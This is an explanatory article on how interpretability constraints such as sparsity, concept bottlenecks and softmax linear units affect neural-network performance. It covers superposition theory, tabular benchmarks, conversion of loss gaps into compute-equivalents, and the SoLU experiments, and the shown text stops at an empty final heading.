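# Measuring the performance cost of interpretability constraints across model families

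## What interpretability constraints are and why they might cost performance

An interpretability constraint is a restriction on a neural network's weights, activations or architecture, imposed to make the network easier to understand. Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so it does not push a network to work in a way that a person can follow. A constraint adds a requirement, such as that most connections be zero or that every prediction pass through a list of named concepts. Meeting that requirement may lower accuracy, increase prediction error or take extra computation. Researchers measure this performance cost against a matched baseline, which is an unconstrained model trained on the same data with the same budget.

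Researchers disagree about whether interpretability constraints have to reduce performance. Work on how networks store information predicts that they will, but work on statistical models of noisy data suggests that they often don't.

### Networks, loss and penalties

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to produce its activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations still depend on the input.

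Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers, the residual stream, for each position in the text, and every layer adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, write the update (leaving out a rescaling step) as:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately, and it contains the neurons that interpretability researchers usually study.

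The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, so a lower loss is better.

Many constraints work by forcing numbers to zero. The L0 of a vector or matrix is its count of nonzero entries, and the L1 is the sum of their absolute values. The vector (0, 3, −0.5, 0) has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 3.5. A penalty adds one of these quantities, multiplied by a chosen factor λ, to the loss that training minimises. An L0 penalty targets sparsity directly, but the count changes in jumps, so gradient-based training has no slope to follow. An L1 penalty has a slope, but it shrinks the large entries along with the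 small ones. Top-k selection uses no penalty. It keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so k = 1 turns the example vector into (0, 3, 0, 0).

### Where and when a constraint acts

| Where it acts | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How many connections are nonzero | Weight-sparse transformers |
| Activations | How many neurons respond strongly at once | Softmax linear units, in which neurons compete |
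| A concept layer | Which information can reach the prediction | Concept bottlenecks, which route it through human-named concepts |
| A separate dictionary | How many features may describe an activation vector | Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few features |

Designers can build a constraint in from the start of training, but then they need a second, unconstrained training run for comparison. They can also convert a finished model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), describes B-cos language models as an example. Developers make these by replacing the standard linear transformations in an ordinary pretrained model with ones that push the weights to align with the input, and then fine-tuning it. Barez and colleagues report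 a similar conversion that makes a trained model's attention sparse.

Researchers normally train a sparse autoencoder after the model itself has been trained, and doing so leaves the model unchanged. The autoencoder reduces performance only when someone replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's approximate reconstruction and runs the rest of the network on that.

### Why forbidding shared neurons should raise the loss

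A network would be easiest to interpret if its neurons were monosemantic, meaning that each responded to only one concept. Real networks contain many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a picture or a reference to a particular person in a text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then try to reconstruct the list.

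A simplified version of their set-up shows why sharing pays. Take three features, A, B and C, each present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0), independently of the others. Two neurons must carry all three, and in this toy their activations may be negative. Give each feature an arrow in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−½, √3/2)
- C = (−½, −√3/2)

The first neuron now responds to all three features and the second to B and C, so both are polysemantic. To read a feature back, the network projects the activations onto that feature's arrow and applies a ReLU. If only A is present, the projections are 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the readings are exact. If only A and B are present, each reads ½ instead of 1, for a total squared error of ½. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero, so the error is 3. Weighting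 each case by its probability gives an expected error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

If the constraint forbids sharing, A and B get a neuron each and C gets none. The network's best option for C is to always guess its average, p, which leaves an expected error of p(1 − p).

The predicted performance loss depends on how rare the features are. When each feature appears once in a hundred inputs, the shared code has an error of about 0.00015, compared with 0.0099 for the dedicated code, which is about 65 times as large. The errors are equal when each feature appears in a third of inputs (p = ⅓). Above that, dedicated neurons do better, so prohibiting the shared code doesn't reduce performance.

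Trained networks show the same dependence. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions, it kept only the two most important features if all five were common. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. They describe a trade-off in which representing another feature lowers the loss, but interference between overlapping features raises it. In a purely linear network, the interference always outweighs the benefit of storing more features than there are dimensions. A ReLU can make the extra features worth storing because it sets negative interference to zero when only one feature is present, as with the −½ readings above.

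*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that features cannot each have a dedicated neuron when there are more features than neurons. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a partial regime in which some features overlap and others are not represented at all.

Language should be an extreme case. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, whose names presumably appear in far fewer than one token in a million. A layer with one feature per neuron would have to drop many such features or be much wider. In the toy networks, an L1 penalty on the activations removed superposition but raised the loss, and they expected "a large performance cost" for real models with a fixed number of neurons.

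They added, however, that the main constraint is computation, and the number of neurons is only a proxy for it. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks per token, so it can have many more neurons for about the same computation. Superposition might help such a model much less, and they thought it plausible that a model without superposition could be competitive.

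Superposition is also unproven for large models. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Where polysemanticity doesn't come from a shortage of neurons, making each neuron represent a single feature might reduce performance only slightly.

### The argument from many good models

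In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. She was writing about uses such as bail decisions and medical risk scores, where the usual alternative to an interpretable model is a black box, a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

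Because data are finite, many different models will usually fit a given dataset almost equally well. Rudin uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. The term comes from the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman named after the Japanese film. If the set is large and its models make different predictions, it probably contains some that simpler functions approximate closely. These simpler functions are nearly as accurate, so they belong to the set too. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives a geometric picture in which a large enough ball of functions around a complicated polynomial also contains a smoother polynomial of lower degree.

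Semenova and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, suggest that the set of models that perform close to the best is large because the outcomes are noisy. Rudin and colleagues (2024) lay out the steps in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. Noise makes the measured loss vary more from sample to sample, so complicated models overfit. The analyst responds by choosing a simpler class of models, and a larger fraction of the models in that class come close to the best.

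Rudin (2018) gives examples of interpretable models that perform about as well as black boxes. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition whose organisers had asked for black boxes with explanations, interpretable models performed just as well as the black boxes.

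By this argument, an accurate interpretable model is likely to exist, but Rudin states that finding one can be computationally hard and can take a good deal of expert time. So even on this view, interpretability may make a model harder to develop.

### How well the tabular evidence holds up

Rudin limited the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, which in practice means tables. The main interpretable model for tables is the generalised additive model, which predicts with a sum of curves, one per column, so a reader can plot what each column contributes. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern version that also allows terms for pairs of columns. The usual black-box alternatives, LightGBM and XGBoost, add up the outputs of many decision trees.

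On 40 datasets, *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) found the EBM slightly ahead, with a mean AUC of 0.9188 against 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The lead depended on synthetic data. On the 24 real-world datasets, LightGBM came first with 0.9094 and the EBM trailed by about 0.0014, which is still a very small loss in performance. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) likewise ranked the EBM above XGBoost on a collection of regression problems, though other black-box models still did better.

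The EBM compares less favorably on a tougher benchmark. In *TabArena*, Erickson and colleagues (2025) rated models by Elo, a score based on head-to-head wins. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) explains that the scale is set so that a default random forest scores 1000. With tuning and ensembling, the EBM reached 1292, LightGBM 1532 and the neural network RealMLP 1569. On the usual Elo scale, the EBM would beat RealMLP on about one dataset in six. Elo ignores the size of each win, but the average gap to the best method on each dataset ranks the three models in the same order, at 14.4% for the EBM, 8.3% for LightGBM and 6.4% for RealMLP.

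Black-box models have also improved since. Tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained to handle new tables, hold the top places in the October 2026 leaderboards that *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces. On 44 regression datasets, the leader's average gap to the best method was 3.5%, against 7.9% for tuned and ensembled LightGBM and 24.5% for linear models. None of the 41 methods is a generalised additive model, so these results don't measure the EBM's current deficit. But matching boosted trees no longer means matching the best black box, and Rudin's 2025 remark that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" on many noisy problems now looks harder to defend.

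*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those explicitly optimising for sparse structure took significantly longer to train. The tabular evidence suggests that the loss of accuracy from interpretability constraints is often small and sometimes zero, depending on the datasets and on how thoroughly the black-box model has been tuned.

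### Why language models may be different

In a 2025 essay, Rudin classes vision and language as "non-noisy" problems, where the input determines the answer, and acknowledges that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there. Next-token prediction does not fit this label well, because many different words can follow the same context. The amount of data may matter more. Noise favours simple models because complicated ones overfit, but overfitting decreases as the amount of data grows. A developer with hundreds of billions of tokens therefore has much less reason to use a simpler class of models than an analyst with a few thousand patient records.

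Tables and text also differ in structure. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models stay competitive on tables because the columns have no spatial or sequential order to exploit, but lose performance where interactions among many features dominate. Text is sequential, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it.

It is also unclear what counts as interpretable. Rudin means models that fit on an index card, but a language model with a billion weights would still have a million after losing 99.9% of them. Rudin said in an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody knows what interpretability means for them.

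Gao and colleagues are more hopeful in their ACL survey, writing that interpretability and performance "need not be mutually exclusive". They sort the designs meant to show this into five groups: transparent functions, alignment with concepts, separable representations, explicit modules and induced sparsity. The works they cite for the claim include Rudin's paper on high-stakes decisions, whose evidence comes mostly from structured data. They are more guarded about the designs themselves, noting that transparent functions can reduce expressive power and training efficiency, and that concept alignment carries what they call an "alignment tax". They also concede that the constraints may still limit what a model can express or how well it generalises, and that most of the designs have been tried only at small or moderate scale.

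## Turning a gap in loss or accuracy into a cost

Suppose a language model trained under an interpretability constraint has a loss of 2.55 nats and its matched baseline has a loss of 2.50. The gap of 0.05 nats could be equivalent to losing a quarter of the training compute or well over half of it, depending on how much further the baseline's loss could fall.

### Units for the gap

Accuracy points, the baseline's percentage of correct answers minus the constrained model's, are the easiest unit to read, but the same one-point drop can mean different relative increases in errors. A drop from 98% to 97% raises the number of errors by half, while a drop from 60% to 59% raises it by 2.5%. Sampling noise also hides small differences, since a model that answers about 70% of 1,000 questions correctly has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A model can even have worse loss than another but better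 accuracy. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey of models that run the same layers several times, reproduces a comparison in which a looped model had a loss 0.0255 nats higher than an ordinary transformer's but a slightly higher average accuracy (42.6% against 42.3%).

Some papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A gap of d nats multiplies perplexity by e^d, so a gap of 0.05 nats raises it by about 5%. The ratio of two perplexities therefore gives the same information as the gap in nats. Either comparison is valid only if the two models split text into tokens in the same way, because the loss is an average per token.

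The effective size multiplier compares model sizes instead. If a constrained model with 1 billion parameters performs as well as an unconstrained one with 700 million, its multiplier is 0.7. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports multipliers between 0.95 and 1.05 for a modified activation function.

The compute-equivalent, f, is the fraction of its training compute that an unconstrained model would need to match the constrained model's loss. If f is 0.73, the constraint is equivalent to losing 27% of the training compute. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) argue for this unit because raw losses are hard to interpret. They put f at 10% for GPT-4 when it runs on an autoencoder's reconstruction of its activations.

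The compute equivalent of a size multiplier depends on how many tokens each model trains on. A model of half the size uses about half the compute if the number of tokens is fixed, and a quarter if tokens scale in proportion to size. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimated that a model 2.7 times larger, stopped well before convergence, reaches the same loss as a nearly converged one with 65% less compute. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to compute. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) dropped an older measure based on effective parameter count because the study that used it had trained all its models on the same number of tokens, which left the large ones undertrained and the small ones overtrained.

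A constraint can also add operations without changing the loss, for instance by inserting an extra layer. Operations added to inference recur each time someone uses the model, whereas those added to training are performed only when the model is trained.

### From nats to compute

To convert a loss gap into compute, researchers use a scaling law, a curve fitted to the losses of models trained with different amounts of compute:

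L(C) = L_floor + A·C^(−a)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training (floating-point operations, or FLOPs), and A and a are fitted constants. L_floor is the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper, interprets this floor as the entropy of natural text. Even an ideal model cannot predict with certainty which of several plausible words a writer chose. The other term is the reducible loss, R.

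The conversion takes four steps:

1. The baseline, trained with compute C, has a loss of L_floor + R, where R = A·C^(−a).
2. The constrained model, trained with the same compute, has a loss of L_floor + R + d.
3. An unconstrained model trained with only fC has a reducible loss of A·(fC)^(−a), which equals R·f^(−a).
4. Setting R·f^(−a) equal to R + d gives **f = (1 + d/R)^(−1/a)**.

So the compute-equivalent depends on the gap as a share of the reducible loss, raised to a power. The Chinchilla fit gives an idea of how large that power is. It has separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

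L(N, D) = L_floor + B/N^α + G/D^β

When a developer splits compute optimally between parameters and tokens, both terms shrink at the same rate, and 1/a equals 1/α + 1/β. The fitted values of α and β were about 0.339 and 0.285, so 1/a is about 6.5. Doubling the compute then removes only about 10% of the reducible loss, so a small gap in nats corresponds to a large difference in compute.

| Reducible loss R | f for a gap of 0.05 nats | Compute lost | Gap that corresponds to f = 0.5 |
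|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 nats | 0.73 | 27% | 0.11 nats |
| 0.3 nats | 0.37 | 63% | 0.03 nats |

### When the cost shrinks in one unit and grows in another

The reducible loss, R, falls as developers train larger models with more compute. If the gap stays at 0.05 nats while R falls from 1.0 to 0.3, the share of compute lost rises from 27% to 63%. If the constraint instead wastes half the compute at every scale, the gap falls from 0.11 nats to 0.03 over the same range of R. A paper that plotted only the gap would make the penalty appear to shrink by more than two thirds, although the constraint still wasted half the compute.

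These cases correspond to different changes in the scaling law. If f is constant, the constrained models have the same floor and exponent but a larger A, so they can match any unconstrained model with a fixed multiple of its compute. If the gap in nats is constant, the constraint has raised the floor. No amount of compute can then close the gap, and f falls towards zero as the baseline improves.

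If the gap shrinks more slowly than the reducible loss as models grow, it gets smaller in nats but equals a larger share of compute. Chudnovsky and colleagues found this pattern when they studied the damage from repeated documents in training data, which is not an interpretability constraint but can be converted in the same way. At the most harmful number of repetitions, the damage was equivalent to losing 19% of compute for a 34-million-parameter model and 33% for a 344-million-parameter model. Converting those losses back with their fitted curve, which has a 1/a of about 3.2, gives gaps of roughly 0.17 and 0.08 nats.

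A single compute-equivalent is therefore incomplete without the scale at which it was measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a new training method as a function of compute, so any one multiplier is the value of that function at a chosen compute budget.

### How uncertainty in the floor affects the answer

Researchers infer the floor from models whose losses are all above it, and different fits can give different values. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 data points from a figure in the Chinchilla paper and refitted the curve. The original optimiser had stopped too early, and their fit gave a floor of 1.82 nats instead of 1.69, with exponents that imply a 1/a of 5.6 instead of 6.5.

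Applying both fits to the same gap of 0.05 nats shows where the disagreement matters:

| Baseline's loss | Compute lost, original fit | Compute lost, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 nats | 22% | 21% |
| 2.1 nats | 53% | 60% |
| 2.0 nats | 62% | 74% |

The choice of fit hardly matters for a weak baseline, but close to the floor it changes the answer by 12 percentage points. The change would be larger if the refit's smaller 1/a did not offset part of it. With 1/a at 6.5 and R at 0.3, an error equal to the refit's standard error of 0.03 nats, in either direction, puts f anywhere from 0.33 to 0.40. At an R of 1.0, the same error changes f by less than 0.01. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the Chinchilla paper's key results withstand sizable errors in the models' parameter counts. That is reassuring about the paper's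 advice on how many tokens to use per parameter, but a compute-equivalent near the floor is more sensitive to error because calculating it involves dividing by a small difference.

Fitting a separate floor to the constrained models can make the conversion less reliable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) fitted floors of 1.857 nats for ordinary models and 1.193 for models with a concept layer. Taken literally, these floors mean that the constrained models would reach a much lower loss given unlimited compute. But the 90% intervals overlap, running from about 1.52 to 1.93 for ordinary models and from 0.49 to 1.59 for constrained ones. The researchers also explain that a fixed-size concept library holds back the smallest constrained models, which makes the curve look steeper than it should. It is safer to convert both losses with the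 baseline's curve.

The floor may also depend on how much text is available. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a scaling law in which, with a fixed amount of data, loss approaches an effective floor above the usual one, however much compute the developer uses. The reducible loss is then smaller than the standard formula implies, so the same gap in nats corresponds to a larger share of the compute.

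Some researchers leave the floor out. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) interpolates between baseline models on a plot of log loss against log compute. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) fits a power law without a floor to the baseline's loss during training, then finds the step at which the baseline reached the other model's loss. For small gaps within the range of the data, leaving out the floor gives nearly the same answer, because curves with and without it have almost the same slope there. The curves diverge when extrapolated beyond the data. The Chinchilla paper found that a model partway through a long learning-rate schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule was planned to end at that point. Reading the curve off a single training run therefore overstates the compute the baseline needs, and so understates the extra compute a constraint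 requires.

Extrapolating any of these curves is risky. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, describe a Rashomon effect in scaling laws, like Rudin's for predictive models. On synthetic data, two fits with errors within 1% of the best possible differed 74.6-fold in the compute they predicted for a given loss, at 300 times the largest training budget. On four real datasets, fits at least as good as the standard procedure's differed by factors of 14 to 146. An f calculated between models that someone actually trained is much safer than one projected to a frontier model.

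One can also bound the cost without a curve. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the value of an enhancement by looking for a smaller enhanced model that beats a larger plain one on a benchmark. For constraints, the method works in reverse. If an unconstrained model trained with a quarter of the compute beats the constrained model, f must be below 0.25. This also works for accuracy, where there may be no smooth curve to invert.

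### Equal parameters, equal tokens or equal compute

All of these conversions assume a fair baseline, which can be matched to the constrained model on parameters, training tokens, or training operations. An ordinary dense transformer takes about 6 × N × D operations to train, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so matching any two of these quantities also matches the third. Many constraints break that relation by changing how many operations each parameter takes part in, and the researcher then has to choose which quantities to match.

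*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Its sparse model had about 85 million parameters and used 12 experts per token in each layer, with each expert equivalent to one neuron. The model reached a perplexity of 33.93, compared with 34.49 for a dense model with the same active computation, so its loss was 0.016 nats lower. A dense model with the same number of parameters reached 29.36, which made the sparse model's loss 0.145 nats higher. That result is unsurprising, because the parameter-matched model did about 93 times as much computation per token in its MLP layers. The small difference from the compute-matched model is weak evidence of an advantage, since repeated runs of the sparse model ranged from 33.93 to 34.37.

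Comparing models at equal tokens rather than equal compute can also change the measured gap. *Looped Transformers* describes a 167-million-parameter model in which a router sets how many times each token passes through the shared layers. An ordinary 315-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens had a loss of 2.7824. The looped model reached 2.7749 on the same number of tokens, with about a quarter fewer operations. Training it on 7 billion more tokens, to match the ordinary model's compute, lowered its loss to 2.7511. Its lead was 0.0075 nats at equal tokens and 0.0313 nats at equal compute, about four times as large.

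Compute matching is usually the best way to measure a constraint's training cost, but a single compute-matched pair of models can be misleading. Ternovtsii and Bilak's compute-matched dense model had feedforward layers only 12 neurons wide. They note that no practitioner would deploy such a model, and a developer with that compute budget would choose a better shape.

An isoFLOP comparison deals with this by searching for the best model size at each compute budget. The Chinchilla paper used nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and trained models of several sizes at each, giving smaller models more tokens to keep total compute fixed. For each budget, the losses plotted against model size form a valley. Models on the left are too small to make full use of their training text, and models on the right are trained on too little text for their size. The minimum of a parabola fitted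 to the points estimates the lowest loss achievable with that budget.

To measure a constraint, a researcher plots loss against model size at a fixed compute budget, once with the constraint and once without it, then compares the lowest points of the two curves. These points may fall at different model sizes, because each design is compared at the size that makes the best use of the budget. Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without a concept layer in a similar way, counting the layer's own operations as part of the budget. Otherwise, the constrained models would have had extra compute.

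The parabola also introduces errors. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that the valley is not exactly parabolic, so the fitted minimum shifts when the range of sizes is wide or off-centre. They measured the wasted compute by inverting the best achievable loss curve, much as the compute-equivalent does. Using published data for Meta's Llama 3, they found that the method's choice of size would waste 6.5% of the compute budget for the largest model. For the Chinchilla data, the waste was 37.9%, or 12.5% after they filtered out unsuitable points. An apparent compute penalty of 5% from an interpretability constraint is within the range of such errors. A badly sized baseline also has a higher loss than it should, which makes the constraint's penalty look smaller.

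Equal training compute also doesn't make two models equally useful in practice. *SMELT* (2026) lists three other quantities that matter. Total parameters limit how much a model can memorise, operations per token determine how much compute it takes to train and run, and the memory cache limits how long a text it can handle. *SMELT* matched all three for a looped mixture-of-experts model by making the layers narrower and adding experts, which brought it within 2.9% of the comparison model on operations, 0.4% on parameters and 4% on cache. A constrained model that performs better at equal compute by using many more parameters may still need more memory to run.

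### Why equal operations can take unequal time

Operation counts leave out the time a processor spends moving data. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and for some calculations the fetching takes longer than the multiplying. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and move 2 trillion bytes per second. A calculation therefore needs at least 156 operations per byte to keep the chip fully busy. A calculation with fewer is memory-bound, meaning that the arithmetic units are idle for part of the time while data is fetched.

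A calculation of one trillion operations can finish in about 3.2 milliseconds at 156 operations per byte. At 10 operations per byte, it has to move 100 billion bytes, which takes 50 milliseconds, or about 16 times as long for the same number of operations.

Constraints that set many weights to zero tend to push models toward being memory-bound. *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Sparse Convolution* (2026) calculated that a dense layer of an image network performs about 96 operations per byte, and that a version with 90% of its weights at zero performs about 9.6. The second figure is right at the threshold for the GPU it considered (thresholds vary with the chip and the number format), so irregular memory access would be enough to make the layer memory-bound. At higher sparsity, the layer was memory-bound even without irregular access. Removing 90% of the operations can therefore reduce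 running time by much less than 90%.

*FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026), a replication study of image-network layers, found that operation counts were not a reliable proxy for running time for dense layers either. In one series of tests, running time dropped abruptly when the number of input channels reached about 480, even though the larger layer required more operations. Such effects come from how a GPU divides up the work. A slowdown measured on one machine therefore depends partly on its hardware and software, and better code could reduce it without changing the model's loss or operation count.

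## Activation functions and gates that let few neurons fire

Two kinds of design limit how many neurons respond to each input. An activation function can weaken most of the neurons after the network has computed them all, or a gate can pick a few in advance and skip the rest. Only the gate saves arithmetic, which can offset a loss in performance.

### The softmax linear unit

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. It is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, so each neuron's output depends only on its own input. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which turns a whole list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. They called the result the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

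SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The fraction for neuron i is exp(xᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(xⱼ) over all the neurons. A neuron therefore keeps most of its value only if its input is well above the other neurons' inputs. Three small vectors from their paper show the effect:

- SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)
- SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (2, 0, 2, 0)
- SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) ≈ (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

A feature that has its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. When two neurons respond strongly and two weakly, the strong pair suppresses the weak pair. Training should therefore tend to give important features their own neurons.

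In preliminary experiments, plain SoLU models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, an effective size multiplier of 0.5 to 0.7. The loss was greater for larger models. It is equivalent to losing roughly 30–50% of the training compute if the number of training tokens is fixed, or about half to three quarters if tokens scale with model size. Elhage and colleagues noted that superposition predicts this result.

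### How LayerNorm removed the penalty

They then found that one more operation restored the performance. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts a vector's mean from each entry and divides by the standard deviation, usually followed by a learned rescaling. They added it directly after SoLU, hoping to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. It did restore performance, but the algebra suggests a less welcome explanation. Write Z for the softmax denominator, the sum of exp(xⱼ):

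1. SoLU(x) = x · exp(x) / Z, with the same Z for every neuron.
2. Multiplying a vector v by a positive constant c multiplies its deviations from the mean by c and its standard deviation by c, so LN(c·v) = LN(v).
3. Setting c = 1/Z gives **LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))**.

The denominator, which shrinks spread-out features, has no effect on anything after the LayerNorm. It changes only the activations that researchers inspect, because they read those activations before the LayerNorm.

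Suppose that one input activates a strong feature with its own neuron, and another activates a weak feature shared between two neurons:

| Feature | Before SoLU | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, one neuron | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
| Weak, two neurons | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the strong feature's vector is about seven times as long as the weak one's, but LayerNorm makes their lengths equal. The shared feature therefore reaches the next layer at full strength, although someone looking at the SoLU activations would probably dismiss it as noise.

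LayerNorm undoes only part of SoLU's effect. The exponential still turns a ratio of 4 to 1 between two neurons' inputs into about 80 to 1 between their outputs. A feature shared across neurons is therefore suppressed whenever a strong neuron fires, and affects the output mainly when none does. Elhage and colleagues suggested that SoLU models have two tiers of features, one aligned with neurons and easy to see, the other hidden in small activations.

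To look for the hidden tier, one researcher took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right" and sorted about a thousand of its activations by whether they fit that description. Far more of the weak activations were unrelated to the two words after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and unblinded, but the result is what one would expect if shared features were getting through.

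### What the 2022 experiment measured

The main experiment compared SoLU models that had the extra LayerNorm with otherwise identical GeLU baselines. The models had between 1 and 64 layers, or about 10 million to 50 billion parameters, and each was roughly four times as large as the one before. At every size, the SoLU model performed like a baseline between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. The losses usually differed by about 0.01 nats in either direction, on totals of 1.6 to 3 nats. The largest SoLU model performed like a baseline 1.01 times its size, and Elhage and colleagues thought the differences were more likely noise than not.

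SoLU slowed training by less than 1%. Results on seven sets of downstream tasks were mixed, with SoLU better at arithmetic and the baseline better at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The researchers reused the baseline's training settings instead of tuning them for SoLU, so the comparison may slightly understate SoLU's performance.

The researchers rated 660 neurons for interpretability. For each of five model sizes, they drew 60 neurons at random from the SoLU model and 60 from the baseline. The last 60 came from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU. Some of the researchers served as the raters. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages on which it fired strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

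| Model | Baseline neurons rated interpretable | SoLU neurons rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

With 60 neurons per model, the standard error of a difference between two such percentages is about 9 points. The gain of 25 points recurred at four sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain of 9 points at 64 layers is one standard error, so the true gain could be zero. Elhage and colleagues didn't know why the gain shrank, but suggested that larger models' neurons may represent subtler concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, or that something about training deep models weakens the effect. The model with LayerNorm alone scored about halfway between the baseline and SoLU, so the softmax did not produce the whole improvement.

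### Why a small measured cost may be misleading

Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying that they now consider the rating method "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments" aimed at monosemantic models. Strong activations show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it fires strongly. They had hoped that this would also indicate how the neuron behaves the rest of the time, but further experiments made that look less likely, at least for designs that push strong activations to be clean. SoLU is especially prone to this problem because any features that bypass it do so in the weak activations, which the raters never saw.

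An outside test was less favourable to SoLU. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained small eight-layer transformers on records of chess games. Chess allows an objective test of how well individual neurons track facts about the board. They used two scores, each from 0 to 1. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each board property, and reconstruction measures how well the whole board can be recovered from the neurons.

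| Dense model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |

SoLU had a slightly higher loss than GeLU and lower scores on both measures of interpretability. Yang and colleagues concluded that "many claims of improved interpretability lack strong empirical support". The scores cover only a narrow set of features, facts about a chessboard, so they could miss a neuron with one clear meaning outside that set. Still, they don't depend on a rater's impression of a few strong activations, and the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that SoLU improves interpretability in general.

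In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues suggest that constraining one part of a network may leave its incentive for superposition intact, so that the shared features reappear elsewhere. They see this as a reason to constrain the whole network. On that reading, SoLU's 30–50% penalty is closer to the performance lost when shared features are actually suppressed, while its multiplier of about 1 measures the effect on performance of a constraint that the network can partly get around.

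### When toy models became monosemantic for free

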